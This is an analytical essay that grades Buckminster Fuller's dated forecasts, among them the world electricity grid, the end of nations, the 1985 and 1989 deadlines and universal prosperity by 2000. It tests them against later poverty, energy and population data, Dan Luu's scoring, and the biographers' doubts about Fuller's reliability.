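# Buckminster Fuller's forecasts and deadlines for humanity, and how they fared

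## How Fuller made forecasts and how others have graded them

Richard Buckminster Fuller (1895–1983) was an American designer, inventor and lecturer, best known for popularising the geodesic dome, a light shell of triangles that encloses a large space without columns. In 1927 he lost his post at a building-materials company, and he later described that year as the start of a lifelong experiment in what one penniless person could do for all humanity. He went on to design a factory-made house and a three-wheeled car, but neither reached mass production. The dome, which he patented in 1954, made him famous. By the 1960s he was touring universities, giving lectures that could run for hours, much of them about the future. He argued that technology could soon give everybody a good life but that humanity might destroy itself first, and he included dates in his predictions.

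Fuller's main forecasts appear in four books. In *Nine Chains to the Moon* (1938) he introduced "ephemeralization", his word for technology doing more and more with less material, energy and time. In *Utopia or Oblivion* (1969) he argued that humanity faced only two outcomes, success for everyone or extinction. In *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth*, published the same year, he explained how far ahead he thought anyone could see. *Critical Path* (1981), which he finished in his eighties, contains his boldest claims about what would happen by specific dates.

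### From inventory to forecast

Fuller's forecasts started from a record of world resources, technical trends and human needs, which he says in *Critical Path* he had kept for fifty-two years. It counted know-how as a resource, along with metals and fuels. The record supplied data for the World Game, his research programme and seminar series, begun in 1969, on using the world's resources to provide for everyone. Players used a flat world map with a hundred dots, each representing one percent of humanity, or 44 million people in 1980.

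From the inventory, Fuller selected quantities that had moved steadily in one direction, such as the strength of alloys and the horsepower of aircraft engines per pound, and the performance of electronics for a given weight and volume. He also tracked how quickly metal was recycled from scrapped machines and buildings, and put the average cycle for all metals at twenty-two years. He reasoned that a fixed stock of metal could serve a growing number of people because each cycle put the same metal into a better design.

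Fuller made forecasts by extending curves. For example, he predicted prosperity for everyone before 2000 by plotting the share of humanity that already enjoyed the benefits of industrial technology and reading off when the line would reach 100 percent. He trusted such lines because of his theory of history, which distinguished events that people bring about through initiative or political reform from deeper trends that no human planning could steer. He seems to have counted the spread of prosperity among the deeper trends, since he called it "scheduled by evolution". This belief gave him little reason to ask what might flatten the curve. He allowed for one interruption, human extinction, but treated prices, wars and stubborn governments mainly as obstacles that would soon be obsolete.

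In *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth*, Fuller recalls that in 1927 he drew on his naval training in navigation, ballistics and logistics to work out how far ahead a competent forecast could reach. He settled on about twenty-five years, which he called "one industrial 'tooling' generation". In roughly that time, he reasoned, industry melts down its existing inventions and puts the metal to new and usually better uses. Most of his 1927 forecasts therefore ran to 1952, and some to 1977.

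This rule is sensible enough for machinery. If factories replace their equipment every quarter-century, much of what they will use in twenty-five years will come from designs that people are already drawing. The turnover of metal is a much weaker guide to whether rival governments will share a power grid. Fuller also had a second, looser idea of forecasting. In *Critical Path* he compares the forecaster to an archer, who shoots farther by drawing the bow farther back, and for that reason he opens the book with several million years of prehistory.

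Fuller says that the events he foresaw in 1927 had occurred "on schedule", but he names none of them in that passage. His evidence is that listeners first told him he was a thousand years ahead of his time, then a hundred, and eventually a little behind it.

### Will happen, will happen if, could happen

Any grading of Fuller depends on what sort of sentence he wrote, because he wrote three sorts and they fail in different ways.

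A flat prediction states that something will happen by a date. Fuller makes one when he writes "I therefore predict" that a single electricity network will join the whole world before the end of the 1980s. Such a prediction is wrong if the event hasn't happened by the date, even if the cables to build the network were available.

Fuller forecast universal prosperity before 2000, provided that humanity did not first kill itself off in ignorance, fear and panic. A conditional forecast like this can be graded on its outcome only if its condition was met. Humanity survived to 2000, so the forecast can be graded on whether universal prosperity arrived by then.

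A feasibility claim states that something could be done by a date with existing means. Fuller wrote that the world had the capability, "which can be fully realized within ten years", to give everyone a higher standard of living than anybody had ever known, using proven technology and metal already out of the ground. He insisted that this was an engineering fact, not a hope. His claim is not refuted just because nobody did this, but a claim this hard to refute should also get less credit if it holds up. Testing it requires working out whether the necessary metal, energy, factories and trained people existed, and whether ten years was long enough to organise them.

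Fuller did not keep the three separate. In the introduction to *Critical Path*, he first describes the success of all humanity by 1989 as something "we're going to accomplish". Seventeen pages later, he calls it an "option" in a race that could go either way. A critic who quotes the first passage and an admirer who quotes the second are therefore both quoting him accurately.

### The jobs that produce nothing

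Fuller's claims about what was feasible rest on arithmetic, so it matters how carefully he handled figures. In *Critical Path*, he repeatedly estimates the share of Americans whose jobs produce no real wealth, by which he meant things that support life. He believed that most jobs were of this kind, and his examples include inspectors of inspectors, reinsurers, spies and gunmakers. He puts the share at 70 percent on page xxxiv, about 90 percent on page 200, and 60 percent on page 223, where he introduces the figure with "As mentioned". He cites no count of jobs in any of the three passages, and he presents the 70 percent as what a computer "will show" once somebody asks it.

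Fuller's dollar figures are worse. He priced a gallon of petroleum at more than a million dollars by charging the heat and pressure that formed it at New York's retail electricity rates. By his reckoning, a commuter who burns three or four gallons a day wastes up to about $4 million. He gives the daily total as $3 trillion on page 200 and $500 trillion on page 223. At $4 million each, the first total implies 750,000 commuters and the second 125 million. About 100 million Americans had jobs in 1980, so his own percentages would give a total between $240 trillion and $360 trillion. The larger of his totals may include commuters abroad, though he does not say so.

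Fuller's job figures range from 60 to 90 percent, which leaves either 40 or 10 percent of workers producing everything that people live on. His plan depends on that share, so the fourfold difference matters even if he meant the figures as rough estimates. He may have meant them that way, since he warned in a footnote that another number in the book, the two million tasks that led up to the Moon landing, was "only a magnitude figure". His argument that many people could stop commuting without loss does not need an exact percentage.

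### Luu's nine predictions

The software engineer Dan Luu has made the most systematic attempt to compare Fuller with other forecasters. He used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing the names himself. He then looked for predictions old enough to judge and graded them strictly as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7 percent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the business author Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Luu found no correct predictions by Fuller, but said there were too few predictions to rate him.

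They came from a single recorded interview, because Luu could find no good long list. He counts nine:

- Radio will transmit people, since atoms and radio waves both have frequencies.
- Undeveloped countries will get the most advanced technology "via the moon".
- People will live on the Moon for a year, supported by a black box weighing 500 pounds.
- The same box will make sewers, water mains and power lines on Earth unnecessary.
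- Machines will take over all physical work.
- The productive capacity of China and India will not matter, only who wins their consumers.
- An accounting system based on energy will measure real wealth.
- Wealth can only increase.
- All this will make the entire world successful.

Luu thinks Fuller was free-associating, moving from one meaning of a word to another with only a "cocktail party" grasp of the subject. He is equally critical of admirers who credit Fuller with foreseeing Bitcoin because Fuller spoke of money based on energy. Luu points out that Bitcoin does not come close to having the properties of the system Fuller described.

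Fuller missed all nine forecasts in Luu's list, but a forecaster who is right one time in ten would do the same about 39 percent of the time, so the result cannot distinguish Fuller from Dixon, the best of the futurists Luu scored. A forecaster who is right half the time would miss all nine only about once in 500 tries, but even that overstates the evidence, because the nine are not independent. The Moon base, the black box and the end of sewers form one chain of thought, and the last three items form another. If the nine are counted as six separate bets, the same forecaster would have a one in 64 chance of missing every time. Luu's list also gives no dates for the nine, so for several of them "incorrect" can only mean "not yet".

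The sample also omits the forecasts Fuller himself would have offered for grading. Its nine items include none of the dated forecasts in *Critical Path*, and none draws on the inventory or the curves. Luu's appendix goes through dozens of predictions by Kurzweil, Kaku and Dixon one by one but has no entry for Fuller. A better sample would resemble the hundred forecasts for the year 2000 that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in the 1960s. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy reports that about 45 percent of those came true, but warns that many were too ambiguous to judge well.

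Luu found more generally that the poor forecasters in his set relied on one or two big ideas, extended growth curves with great confidence, and seldom examined their past errors. Fuller's assurance that everything since 1927 had happened on schedule fits that description well, since he gave no list of what had and had not.

### The Institute's list, and a magazine panel fifty years on

The Buckminster Fuller Institute, which looks after his legacy, takes the opposite view. Its page *Fuller's Influence* says he made "a number of important and accurate predictions about the future of our society". The only one it names with a date is a 1959 forecast that humanity would conquer poverty by the year 2000, which it says the US National Academy of Sciences "confirmed" in 1977. At most, the Academy could have agreed in 1977 that this was possible. A few lines later the Institute itself makes only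 that weaker claim, saying that the end of poverty "may still seem like a distant possibility" but that the resources and technology exist and only the will is missing. It never acknowledges that the prediction was wrong. The forecast also looked forty-one years ahead, well past the limit that Fuller set for himself. The other achievements on the page, including his early support for renewable energy and the carbon molecules that chemists named after him, are not forecasts.

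In July 1976, *National Geographic* asked five thinkers about America's future: Fuller, the writer Isaac Asimov, the publisher Gerard Piel, the planner Edmund Bacon and the lawyer Richard Babcock. Fifty years later, *Bicentennial on Semiquincentennial*, in the newsletter College Towns, compared their forecasts with what had happened. It credited Asimov with foreseeing a world in which every citizen can communicate instantly with every other, and Piel with expecting birth rates to fall as poor countries grew richer. Piel and Bacon were right about the revival of city centres, though Piel was wrong that the suburbs were finished. Fuller had foreseen the United States, China and the Soviet Union joining in an intercontinental power grid, and had said that it was "highly feasible" to look after all humanity at higher standards than anyone had known. The reviewer concluded that the world had not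 got there. That is a fair judgement of the grid forecast, but it does not refute the second statement, which was about what could be done. The review is also one writer's reading, with no scoring rule and very little about Fuller.

### Fuller as a witness to his own record

Much of the case for Fuller's foresight rests on his own word, which his biographers have found unreliable. Alec Nevala-Lee, who worked through Fuller's archives for the biography *Inventor of the Future* (2022), writes of "misinformation and outright falsehoods" in the lectures and books. He still concludes that Fuller is indispensable, as a role model and as a warning, and rates ephemeralization Fuller's most enduring idea. Reviewing the biography, The New York Review of Books called Fuller a "nonstop fabulist" who lied about his grades, his naval service and his failed businesses. Reason's *Buckminster Fuller Helped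 Inspire Our Future* described the man in the biography as an "often prevaricating credit hog". Fuller's estate disputes Nevala-Lee's conclusions, according to one of the reviews collected in Book Marks' *Inventor of the Future*.

Sympathetic judges tend to praise Fuller for something other than the accuracy of his forecasts. Jonathon Keats, who wrote a book arguing that Fuller's ideas are more relevant than ever, told Alabama Public Radio (2016) that most of the projects failed in one way or another but that their sincerity still has force. The futurist Ross Dawson, in *Best futurists ever*, admires him for talking five decades ago about issues that now dominate discussion of the future.

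Nevala-Lee's biography casts the most doubt on Fuller's claim about 1927. Fuller's evidence that his twenty-five-year method worked is his own recollection of forecasts from that year. He also used to say that he spent the next two years thinking in near-total silence, but Nevala-Lee found that he never stopped talking, according to The New York Review of Books.

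## The utopia-or-oblivion deadline, the world power grid and the end of nations

Fuller published his deadlines for humanity, so they are easier to check than his memories of 1927. According to *Buckminster Fuller as Captain of Spaceship Earth* (Anker, 2007), he warned in the early 1960s that population growth and wasted energy would cause a collapse around 1972 unless policies changed. That date had passed before he set his other deadlines. As a remedy, he proposed in 1961 a World Design Science Decade, to run from 1965 to 1975. The writer Gene Keyes, who admired him, wrote that he had some "magnificent organizational failures".

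### 1985, 1989 and 2000

Fuller named 1985 in an essay for the Philadelphia Daily News, which had asked him where the world would be in 2025. *CoEvolution Quarterly*, an offshoot of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, also printed the essay in spring 1975. Fuller answered that the planet would still be circling the Sun, but that the question of whether anyone would be alive on it would "probably be resolved by cosmic evolution as early as 1985". He saw no point in looking fifty years ahead when humans might not reach the twenty-first century. He gave no calculation for the year, but in an interview two or three years before it, he still called 1985 the critical year.

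The essay also contains two conditional forecasts that are easier to judge than the deadline. Fuller wrote that people would be alive in the twenty-first century "only if the struggle for existence has been completely disposed of" by abundance for all. If they were, he added, money and business competition would be extinct, and war and politics would interest only historians. A single world management, modelled on the American city manager, would act on a continuous computer reading of what the majority wanted. Humanity reached the new century with the struggle for existence unfinished and with money, war and politics intact, so both forecasts were wrong. The essay also gives a date for one idea on Luu's list, the transmission of people by radio, which Fuller thought "may well" happen before 2000.

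In *Critical Path*, Fuller changes the date to 1989, basing it on the ages of children rather than on his inventory of metals or his curves of engine power. He observed that children aged ten and under in 1980 had never known a time before the Moon landing, and that some of them were writing to ask him why adults couldn't make the world work for everyone. By 1989 the oldest would be twenty, "just the right age" to carry out the design science revolution, his proposed way to create plenty through better-designed technology rather than politics. Many people of about that age did join revolutions in 1989, in Leipzig, Prague and Bucharest, but those were political revolutions, the kind Fuller had advised against.

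By the end of the century, he said, the world had to rehouse four billion people in mass-produced dwellings delivered by aircraft and in cities each covered by a single dome. It also had to replace money with a system of accounts in units of energy and time. No country attempted either task. Rehousing four billion people over the twenty years from 1980 would have meant providing new homes for about 550,000 people every day.

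Fuller's best-known statement of the dilemma comes from the same introduction, where he calls the outcome "a touch-and-go relay race right up to the final moment". Admirers often credit the line to *Utopia or Oblivion*. The futurist David Houle does so in *Utopia or Oblivion?* (2020), where he quotes it with a sentence about humanity's "final exam" and dates both to 1969. The two sentences appear almost side by side in *Critical Path*, in a passage that looks back on 1969 as the year when hope first became realistic, so the wording almost certainly dates from 1981. Fuller therefore published the line after 1972 had passed and four years before 1985, whereas the 1969 date makes it look like an early prophecy.

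### Why Fuller saw only two outcomes

Fuller's argument starts from his claim that plenty for everyone had become possible around 1970. He thought selfishness had made a kind of sense before then. Thomas Malthus had concluded around 1800 that population would always outrun food, and capitalists and communists had both inherited the belief that there was not enough for everybody, which meant each side had to arm against the other. In *Doomsday May Be Cancelled*, a glowing review of Fuller's *Critical Path*, the novelist Robert Anton Wilson (1981) compares the two sides to men dying of thirst who fight over a teaspoon of water in a rainstorm.

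Fuller expected the news of plenty to cause panic among officials. He argued that governments, religions and most big businesses draw their strength from promising relief from scarcity, so the success of all humanity would ruin them, and their officials would "push the atomic-bomb release buttons". He therefore wanted the switch to energy accounting finished before the panic could begin. He also ruled out any outcome between utopia and oblivion because he believed that humans exist to solve problems on behalf of the universe, and that they were now sitting an examination in it, which they would either pass or fail.

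The predicted panic is the weakest part of Fuller's forecast. He gives no example of an institution that chose to destroy itself and everyone else because its members were about to become rich. Only a small number of political leaders and military officers could launch nuclear weapons, so most of the officials he had in mind, such as those in churches and insurance companies, could not have done so. Institutions that lose their purpose can also find a new one.

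Fuller's claims about nuclear weapons were better founded. In June 1983, less than a month before he died, he had volunteers cover a World Game map with 50,000 pink bingo chips, one for every nuclear bomb he believed was ready for use. Each chip was five-sixteenths of an inch across, which he said represented the average area of total devastation at the map's scale. In the Buckminster Fuller Institute's transcript, *Earthians’ Critical Moment*, he tells the volunteers to keep to dry land, where the people are, and the chips soon pile up. He called limited nuclear war "absolute junk" and said the bombs could kill all of humanity in half an hour, because automated responses would launch every one of them.

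Fuller's count was fair, if anything low, since later estimates put the world total for 1983 nearer 60,000. But he exaggerated in picturing complete coverage. A 500-kiloton explosion, larger than that of an average warhead of the time, flattens ordinary houses out to about three and a half miles, an area of roughly 40 square miles. Fifty thousand such explosions would devastate some 2 million square miles, or less than 4 percent of the world's land, enough to destroy every city many times over but not to reach every village. Still, Fuller may have been closer to the truth than his chips were. In December 1983, after his death, a group of American scientists published calculations of a "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sunlight and crops fail in countries that no bomb has hit.

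### A world grid before the end of the 1980s

Fuller's way out of the dilemma began with electricity. Demand for power rises by day and falls at night, so every region keeps generators that sit idle much of the time. He reasoned that if cables joined the day and night sides of the Earth, idle generators on one side could supply the other, doubling the world's usable capacity without any new power stations. The grid would also let windmills anywhere supply customers around the world. He made the grid the World Game's highest priority.

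The plan depended on transmitting electricity over long distances. By Fuller's account, engineers could deliver it no farther than about 350 miles in the first half of the century. He believed new technology had raised the limit to 1,500 miles by around 1960, enough for a line from Alaska across the Bering Strait to the Soviet Union's Siberian dams. The network could then extend to Europe, Africa, China and India. He said the Canadian prime minister Pierre Trudeau gave the plan to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, whose experts called it "feasible" and "desirable".

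Fuller expected computers to bring about a world power grid within the decade. He told two stories in which computers had settled old disputes. In the first, set in 1953, the union leader Walter Reuther had computers work out whether General Motors would earn more by granting or refusing a huge pay demand. They showed that it would earn more by granting it, the company's own computers gave the same result, and the directors gave in. In the second, set later, America's private utilities refused to link their networks to the government's rural grid until a computer showed that linking them would raise their profits by 30 percent. Fuller inferred that governments would soon put the question of a world grid to a computer, trust its lack of political bias and follow its answer.

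Even if both stories are accurate, they don't support the conclusion he drew from them. The directors of General Motors and the utilities already wanted profit and needed only to learn how to get more of it. The United States and the Soviet Union had no common measure like profit. A government deciding whether to rely on a rival for electricity has to weigh cheap power against the risk that the rival will cut it off, and no computer could make that decision for both sides.

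Fuller's prediction of a world grid was unconditional, and it failed. In 2026 there are still few power links between continents, and most have low capacity. Cables join Spain to Morocco and Egypt to Jordan, and Turkey's grid is synchronized with the rest of Europe's. The link between Spain and Morocco can carry about as much power as one large power station produces. No power line crosses the Bering Strait or the Atlantic, Australia's grid is isolated, and no line yet connects Panama to Colombia, which would join the grids of North and South America. The United States still has three main grids with only weak links between them.

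The plan's engineering claim has held up much better. No power line 1,500 miles long was in service when Fuller wrote, but China has operated one of more than 2,000 miles since 2019. Doubling the world's capacity was never realistic, because hospitals, refrigerators, street lights and many factories keep running at night, leaving well under half of a region's generators free to supply the other side of the world.

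### The end of nations and the end of population growth

Fuller expected the grid to cause the "swift disappearance" of the world's 150 nations. He compared them to 150 admirals on one ship, each ordering a different course, and to blood clots that stopped metals and other goods from circulating. He thought that once everyone paid the same price for energy, kilowatt-hours would replace national currencies and borders would serve no purpose. *The Futurists*, a 1960s essay in Time, had already listed him among those who believed that politics would fade away amid general plenty. Anker is more critical, describing this hope as a vision of an "elitist world without politics" run by designers.

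The number of nations went up, with United Nations membership growing from 154 at the end of 1980 to 193 now. Fuller's forecast was conditional on a world grid, which nobody built, so strictly speaking it remains untested, but there have been smaller tests. The Soviet Union had one of the largest unified power systems on Earth and broke into fifteen countries in 1991. Ukraine cut its link to the Russian grid in February 2022, hours before the invasion, and joined the European network three weeks later. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania made the same move in February 2025. In these cases governments redrew the grid to suit their alliances, the opposite of what Fuller expected.

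He went further in the chapter on the World Game, where he wrote that humanity "will perish" unless it gave up national sovereignty and adopted his energy accounting "forthwith". Humanity has done neither in the forty-five years since, and it has survived. He gave no year, so the forecast can't strictly be called wrong, but "forthwith" suggests a deadline much shorter than forty-five years.

Fuller also concluded that the world's population would stop growing when and if the grid was complete. He had plotted birth rates against energy use for the world's countries and found that as one rose the other fell, "without exception" and "at exactly the same rate". His own graphs do not support "exactly". In the one for the Soviet Union, energy use per person roughly doubles between the late 1950s and the late 1970s, while the birth rate falls by little more than a quarter, from 25 to 18 per thousand.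 The graphs also cover energy of every kind, measured in kilograms of coal, though Fuller wrote about electricity.

This forecast too is untested, since there is no grid, but the trend behind it was real. The world's birth rate has fallen from about 28 per thousand in 1980 to about 16 today, and the average number of children per woman has fallen from nearly four to a little over two. The population still grew from 4.4 billion to more than 8 billion, because the large generations born earlier were having children. The decline in births per woman does not seem to require plentiful electricity. In Bangladesh the average fell from more than six children to about two, helped by family planning and schooling for girls, while electricity use per person stayed at a small fraction of the world average.

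### Neither utopia nor oblivion

Fuller's utopia-or-oblivion deadline failed in 1985, 1989 and 2000, as each date passed with neither outcome. Humanity neither destroyed itself nor converted its weapons industry to "livingry", his word for technology that supports life. World military spending is now above $2.5 trillion a year. Thirty years after Fuller's death, an admirer conceded in HuffPost that the world was no closer to his vision and might be farther from it.

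Fuller's defenders usually argue that he was offering a choice, not a forecast. His own words support this well, since he ended the essay on 2025 by telling readers that the result depended on them and not on anyone they elected. A warning can also succeed by preventing what it warns of. But Fuller specified what humanity had to do to escape oblivion, and it escaped without doing it. The stock of nuclear weapons peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and has since fallen to around 12,000. Much of the fall followed treaties negotiated from 1987 on by American and Soviet leaders, members of the political class that Fuller considered incapable of solving the problem.

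Others maintain that the race between utopia and oblivion is still on. Fuller's daughter, Allegra Fuller Snyder, told *Metropolis* magazine that her father had worried about a drift towards oblivion and that the world was now getting there because of global warming (Brammer (2016), *A Conversation with Buckminster Fuller’s Daughter, Allegra Fuller Snyder*).

Houle calls the 2020s humanity's last-chance decade and writes that time will be up "quite possibly, by 2030". Both have kept Fuller's two outcomes but changed the threat from bombs to climate. Houle at least gives a date that readers will soon be able to check. Without a date, the outcome can always be postponed, so the claim can't be tested and is no longer a forecast.

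Stewart Brand, who edited CoEvolution Quarterly, wrote that "Prediction is fiction" a few pages before the essay on 2025. He named Fuller among the forecasters whose fears and desires give their stories unity and make them easy to believe. Brand then went through the magazine's forecasts from the previous year and listed the food shortages, epidemics and economic collapse that had not happened.

### How much survival proves

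Humanity's survival past 2000 is only weak evidence that the danger was never serious. Suppose somebody in 1983 thought the yearly chance of catastrophe was equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.1 percent. The chance of getting through the seventeen years to 2000 would be about 84 percent at the higher rate (0.99 to the power of 17) and about 98 percent at the lower. Because survival was likely either way, it would reduce the probability of the higher rate only from 50 percent to about 46 percent (84 divided by the sum of 84 and 98). Another twenty-six years of survival, to 2026, would reduce it only to about 40 percent.

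Humanity's survival does count heavily against a claim as strong as Fuller's. Suppose he meant that a world without universal plenty had a 90 percent chance of destroying itself by 2000. Someone who had thought this estimate and one of 0.1 percent equally likely to be right should have lowered the probability of Fuller's to about 9 percent when the century ended. That reduction may be too large, because people can make this calculation only if humanity survives, and philosophers disagree about how much to correct for that.

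Near misses are better evidence about the risk than survival alone. In September 1983, less than three months after Fuller died, a Soviet early-warning system signalled that five American missiles were on their way. Fuller had good reason to fear automated systems, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, did not panic and correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

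## A high standard of living for all humanity before 2000

Fuller's forecast of universal prosperity before 2000 can be tested against how people were living by then. His claim that it could be achieved in ten years needs a separate test. In the Buckminster Fuller Institute's transcript from June 1983, he says that this had been possible since 1970, if the world had put the metal going into armaments into livingry. People would have lived entirely on their "energy income", his term for energy that keeps arriving, such as sun, wind, water and tides, and given up fossil and nuclear fuel for good. Nobody tried this, but the forecast did not depend on anyone adopting a ten-year plan, because Fuller thought prosperity was already spreading.

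### The curve of haves

Fuller called the people who enjoyed the benefits of industrial technology "haves". He thought they had made up about 1 percent of humanity for most of history, and he put them at about 40 percent in 1961 and 50 percent in 1970. His next figure is 60 percent, but its date is unclear. In *Critical Path*, he writes that the gain took "only three quarters of the twentieth century", which suggests 1975, but in the same sentence he refers to "this eighty years", which suggests 1980.

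The forecast follows from Fuller's figures only if the 60 percent belongs to 1975 rather than 1980. Steady growth from 50 percent in 1970 to 60 percent in 1975 adds two points a year and reaches 100 percent in 1995. If the 60 percent belongs to 1980, growth is one point a year and reaches 100 percent in 2020. The share grew by just over one point a year from 1961 to 1970, which fits the later date much better. Fuller spoke of a curve, so he may have imagined the share growing by a constant percentage each year. It would then reach 100 percent in 1989 using the earlier date, or in 2008 using the later one.

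Neither shape is a good guide to the end of such a process, because the share of people who have something new usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. In the simplest version, the ratio of haves to have-nots grows by the same factor in each period. In Fuller's figures, that ratio rose by half in nine years, from 40:60 in 1961 to 50:50 in 1970. If it had kept rising at that rate, the haves would have reached 60 percent of humanity in 1979, 79 percent in 2000 and 92 percent in 2024, so about a fifth would still have been have-nots in 2000.

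The spread of electricity shows why progress slows when fewer people are left to reach. SEforALL's *Universal Electricity Access by 2030* reports that 89 million people gained electricity in 2024, but that the number without it fell by only 11.5 million. Populations are growing fastest in the places that lack it, and 80 percent of those without it live in just 22 countries. The countries that could easily connect everyone have already done so.

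Fuller also never defined precisely what made somebody a "have". He wrote that the 60 percent of humanity he counted as haves coped with life better than the most powerful monarch of 1900, lived twice as long as people had then, travelled twenty times as far and were 95 percent literate. But the industrialised countries, including the Soviet bloc, held only about a quarter of humanity in 1980. More than half of his haves must therefore have lived in poorer countries, where most people had never boarded an aeroplane. Some of his evidence covered only the United States. He noted that the average family there was moving out of town every three years instead of every five, and that the number of millionaires had quintupled between 1971 and 1979, though prices also rose by about 80 percent in that period.

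### What had happened by 2000, and since

The official figures show large gains on every measure and universal success on none.

| | About 1980 | 2000 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living on less than $1.90 a day | 43% | 28% | 9% (2018) |
| Undernourished | about 20%, by an older method | about 13% | 7.8% (2025) |
| With electricity at home | no reliable count | 78% | 92% (2024) |
| Life expectancy at birth | about 61 years | about 66 years | about 73 years |
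| Adults who can read and write | just under 70% | about 81% | about 88% |

The poverty row comes from IndexMundi's *Poverty headcount ratio at $3.20 a day*, a copy of World Bank data that seems mislabelled, since its numbers nearly match those that IPS's *The Geography of Poverty* (2016) gives for the Bank's former line of $1.90. The Bank has since raised its poverty line to $3 a day in 2021 prices. By that standard, the number of extremely poor people fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty*. The latest hunger figure, about 645 million people, is from UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026). The electricity figures are from *Tracking SDG7* (2024) and later data, both from ESMAP, the World Bank's energy programme.

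Fuller's forecast was wrong. In 2000, about 1.7 billion people lived on less than $1.90 a day, and more than a fifth of humanity had no electricity.

His error was partly one of timing. If the "haves" are people above the $1.90 line, they made up 57 percent of humanity in 1981, close to his 60 percent, and 72 percent in 2000. If they are people with electricity, they made up 78 percent in 2000 and 92 percent in 2024, almost exactly where the S-curve puts it. The match is partly luck, since Fuller chose neither measure, but it suggests he had a fair idea of how fast the basic benefits of industry were spreading and went wrong by assuming the pace would hold until everyone had them.

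Fuller was much further off by the standard he had promised. In 1983 he told the volunteers that he meant proper food, clothing, housing and sanitation for everyone, plus "a very great deal" of what people wanted beyond these needs, including travel. The $3 line is far below that standard. It would not pay for a healthy diet, as Our World in Data's *Share of population living in extreme poverty* (2026) points out, whereas the United States sets its poverty line at roughly $27 a day. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) reports that nearly half of humanity, 3.7 billion people, live on less than $8.30 a day. Nearly one person in three cannot afford a healthy diet, according to UNICEF's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026).

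Fuller was right about the direction of change. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, while Fuller held that there was enough for all. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, estimates that about 60 percent of humanity was extremely poor in 1950, but warns that the early figures are uncertain. Measured poverty can drop suddenly when a country changes how it asks households about spending, as happened in China in 2013, but such changes don't explain the fall since 1981. Mahler, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Comparable Global Poverty Trends*, corrected for them in three ways and found a broadly similar fall worldwide.

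Some scholars reject the World Bank's poverty line and instead compare incomes with the local price of food, shelter, clothing and fuel. By that measure, extreme poverty fell only from 23 percent in 1980 to 17 percent in 2011, according to Naked Capitalism's *Has Extreme Poverty Really Plunged Since the 1980s?* (2025). On this evidence, Fuller underestimated how many people could already afford these basics in 1980 and greatly overestimated how quickly the rest would be able to.

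Progress also no longer looks like an inevitable part of evolution, and the share of people living well could fall, which Fuller's curve did not allow for. The extreme poverty rate has not fallen since 2019. Mahler calculates that if each country stays on its present path, the rate will rise from about 10 percent to about 15 percent by 2050, mainly because poor countries' populations are growing much faster.

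### Could it have taken ten years?

In a World Game report of about 1970, Fuller wrote that the technology going into war preparation, on which the world spent $200 billion a year, could bring everyone economic success "within one quarter century". By 1983 he had shortened the period to ten years, but he was still counting from 1970, so later advances in technology cannot explain the change.

The same report describes how little modelling lay behind either figure. In the summer of 1969, twenty-six people spent eight weeks in New York working on the world's electricity, food and housing, and concluded that the world could succeed for everyone. The next summer, thirty-four people met in Carbondale, Illinois, to begin turning such plans into computer models. They were working with "extremely generalized conceptions" of population, food and energy, and doing much of the arithmetic by hand. The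 university's computer soon ran out of memory, and they proposed a bigger one. Fuller was presenting his conclusion as a matter of engineering before his own researchers had a working model of the world.

The findings on food have held up best. Fuller wrote that the planet could feed everyone well, but that nations, trade barriers and hoarding kept food from reaching people. Farmers in 1980 did produce about 2,500 calories a day per person, enough for everyone if shared evenly. In 1983, however, he exaggerated the death toll from hunger by saying that 75,000 people starved to death every day. That would be 27 million a year, more than half of all deaths.

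He was less convincing on energy saving. He estimated that the American economy turned only 5 percent of its energy into useful work, and that proven technology could raise this to 15 percent and cut consumption by two-thirds. The arithmetic is right, but reaching 15 percent would have meant replacing most of the country's cars, furnaces and buildings, which is slow even when better versions are already on sale.

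The arms budget gives a rough idea of what the whole plan could have achieved. Dividing $200 billion a year among the poorer half of humanity in 1970 would have given each person about $108 a year, or some $2.50 a day in today's money. That could have ended much extreme poverty, since a dollar buys more in a poor country. It would not have given anyone a better life than the richest people had at the time, when American output per head was about $5,000 a year. Fuller would have objected that money is the wrong measure because better design gets more use out of the same metal and energy, a gain he put at 99-fold. But a gain of that size in electronics does not make a bricklayer or a nurse 99 times as productive.

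A ten-year timetable also conflicts with Fuller's own account of how long inventions take to catch on. In an essay the Buckminster Fuller Institute published as *Livingry*, he puts the lag between invention and industrial use at two years in electronics, ten for cars and fifty to seventy-five for the family house. He thought emergencies could shorten the lag, and American car makers did switch to tanks and aircraft within about a year in 1942. But they were filling a single customer's orders, in factories that already had roads, power and trained staff. South Korea's and China's escapes from poverty, two of the fastest on record, took roughly thirty and forty years.

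An effort on a wartime scale might have ended the worst poverty within the original quarter-century, but giving everybody an unprecedented standard of living in ten years was impossible.

### Sunlight and the end of fossil fuels

Fuller supported the energy half of his plan by writing that the sunlight reaching Earth each minute carries more energy than all humanity uses in a year. Sunlight arrives at a rate of about 173,000 terawatts, or some 10 exajoules a minute (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). People used roughly 300 exajoules in 1980, an amount that sunlight takes about half an hour to deliver.

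His other versions of the ratio are further off. In the introduction to *Critical Path*, he says that humanity consumes one four-millionth of 1 percent of its energy income, which would make the income 400 million times consumption. In his essay on livingry, he gives the share as less than 1/500,000 of 1 percent, which would make the income more than 50 million times consumption. The true ratio in 1980 was about 18,000.

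Even 18,000 times is far more than enough, so the errors don't weaken his argument that the supply is ample. The obstacle was the cost of capturing and storing the energy. Adjusted for inflation, solar panels cost more than a hundred times as much per watt in 1980 as they do today, and Fuller himself estimated that storing wind power in batteries wasted 75 percent of it.

The world did not phase out fossil fuels within ten years, or even within forty. Coal, oil and gas supplied about 85 percent of its energy in 1980 and still supply about 80 percent, and people now burn roughly twice as much of them as they did then. Nuclear plants, which Fuller also wanted to close, produce about 9 percent of the world's electricity.

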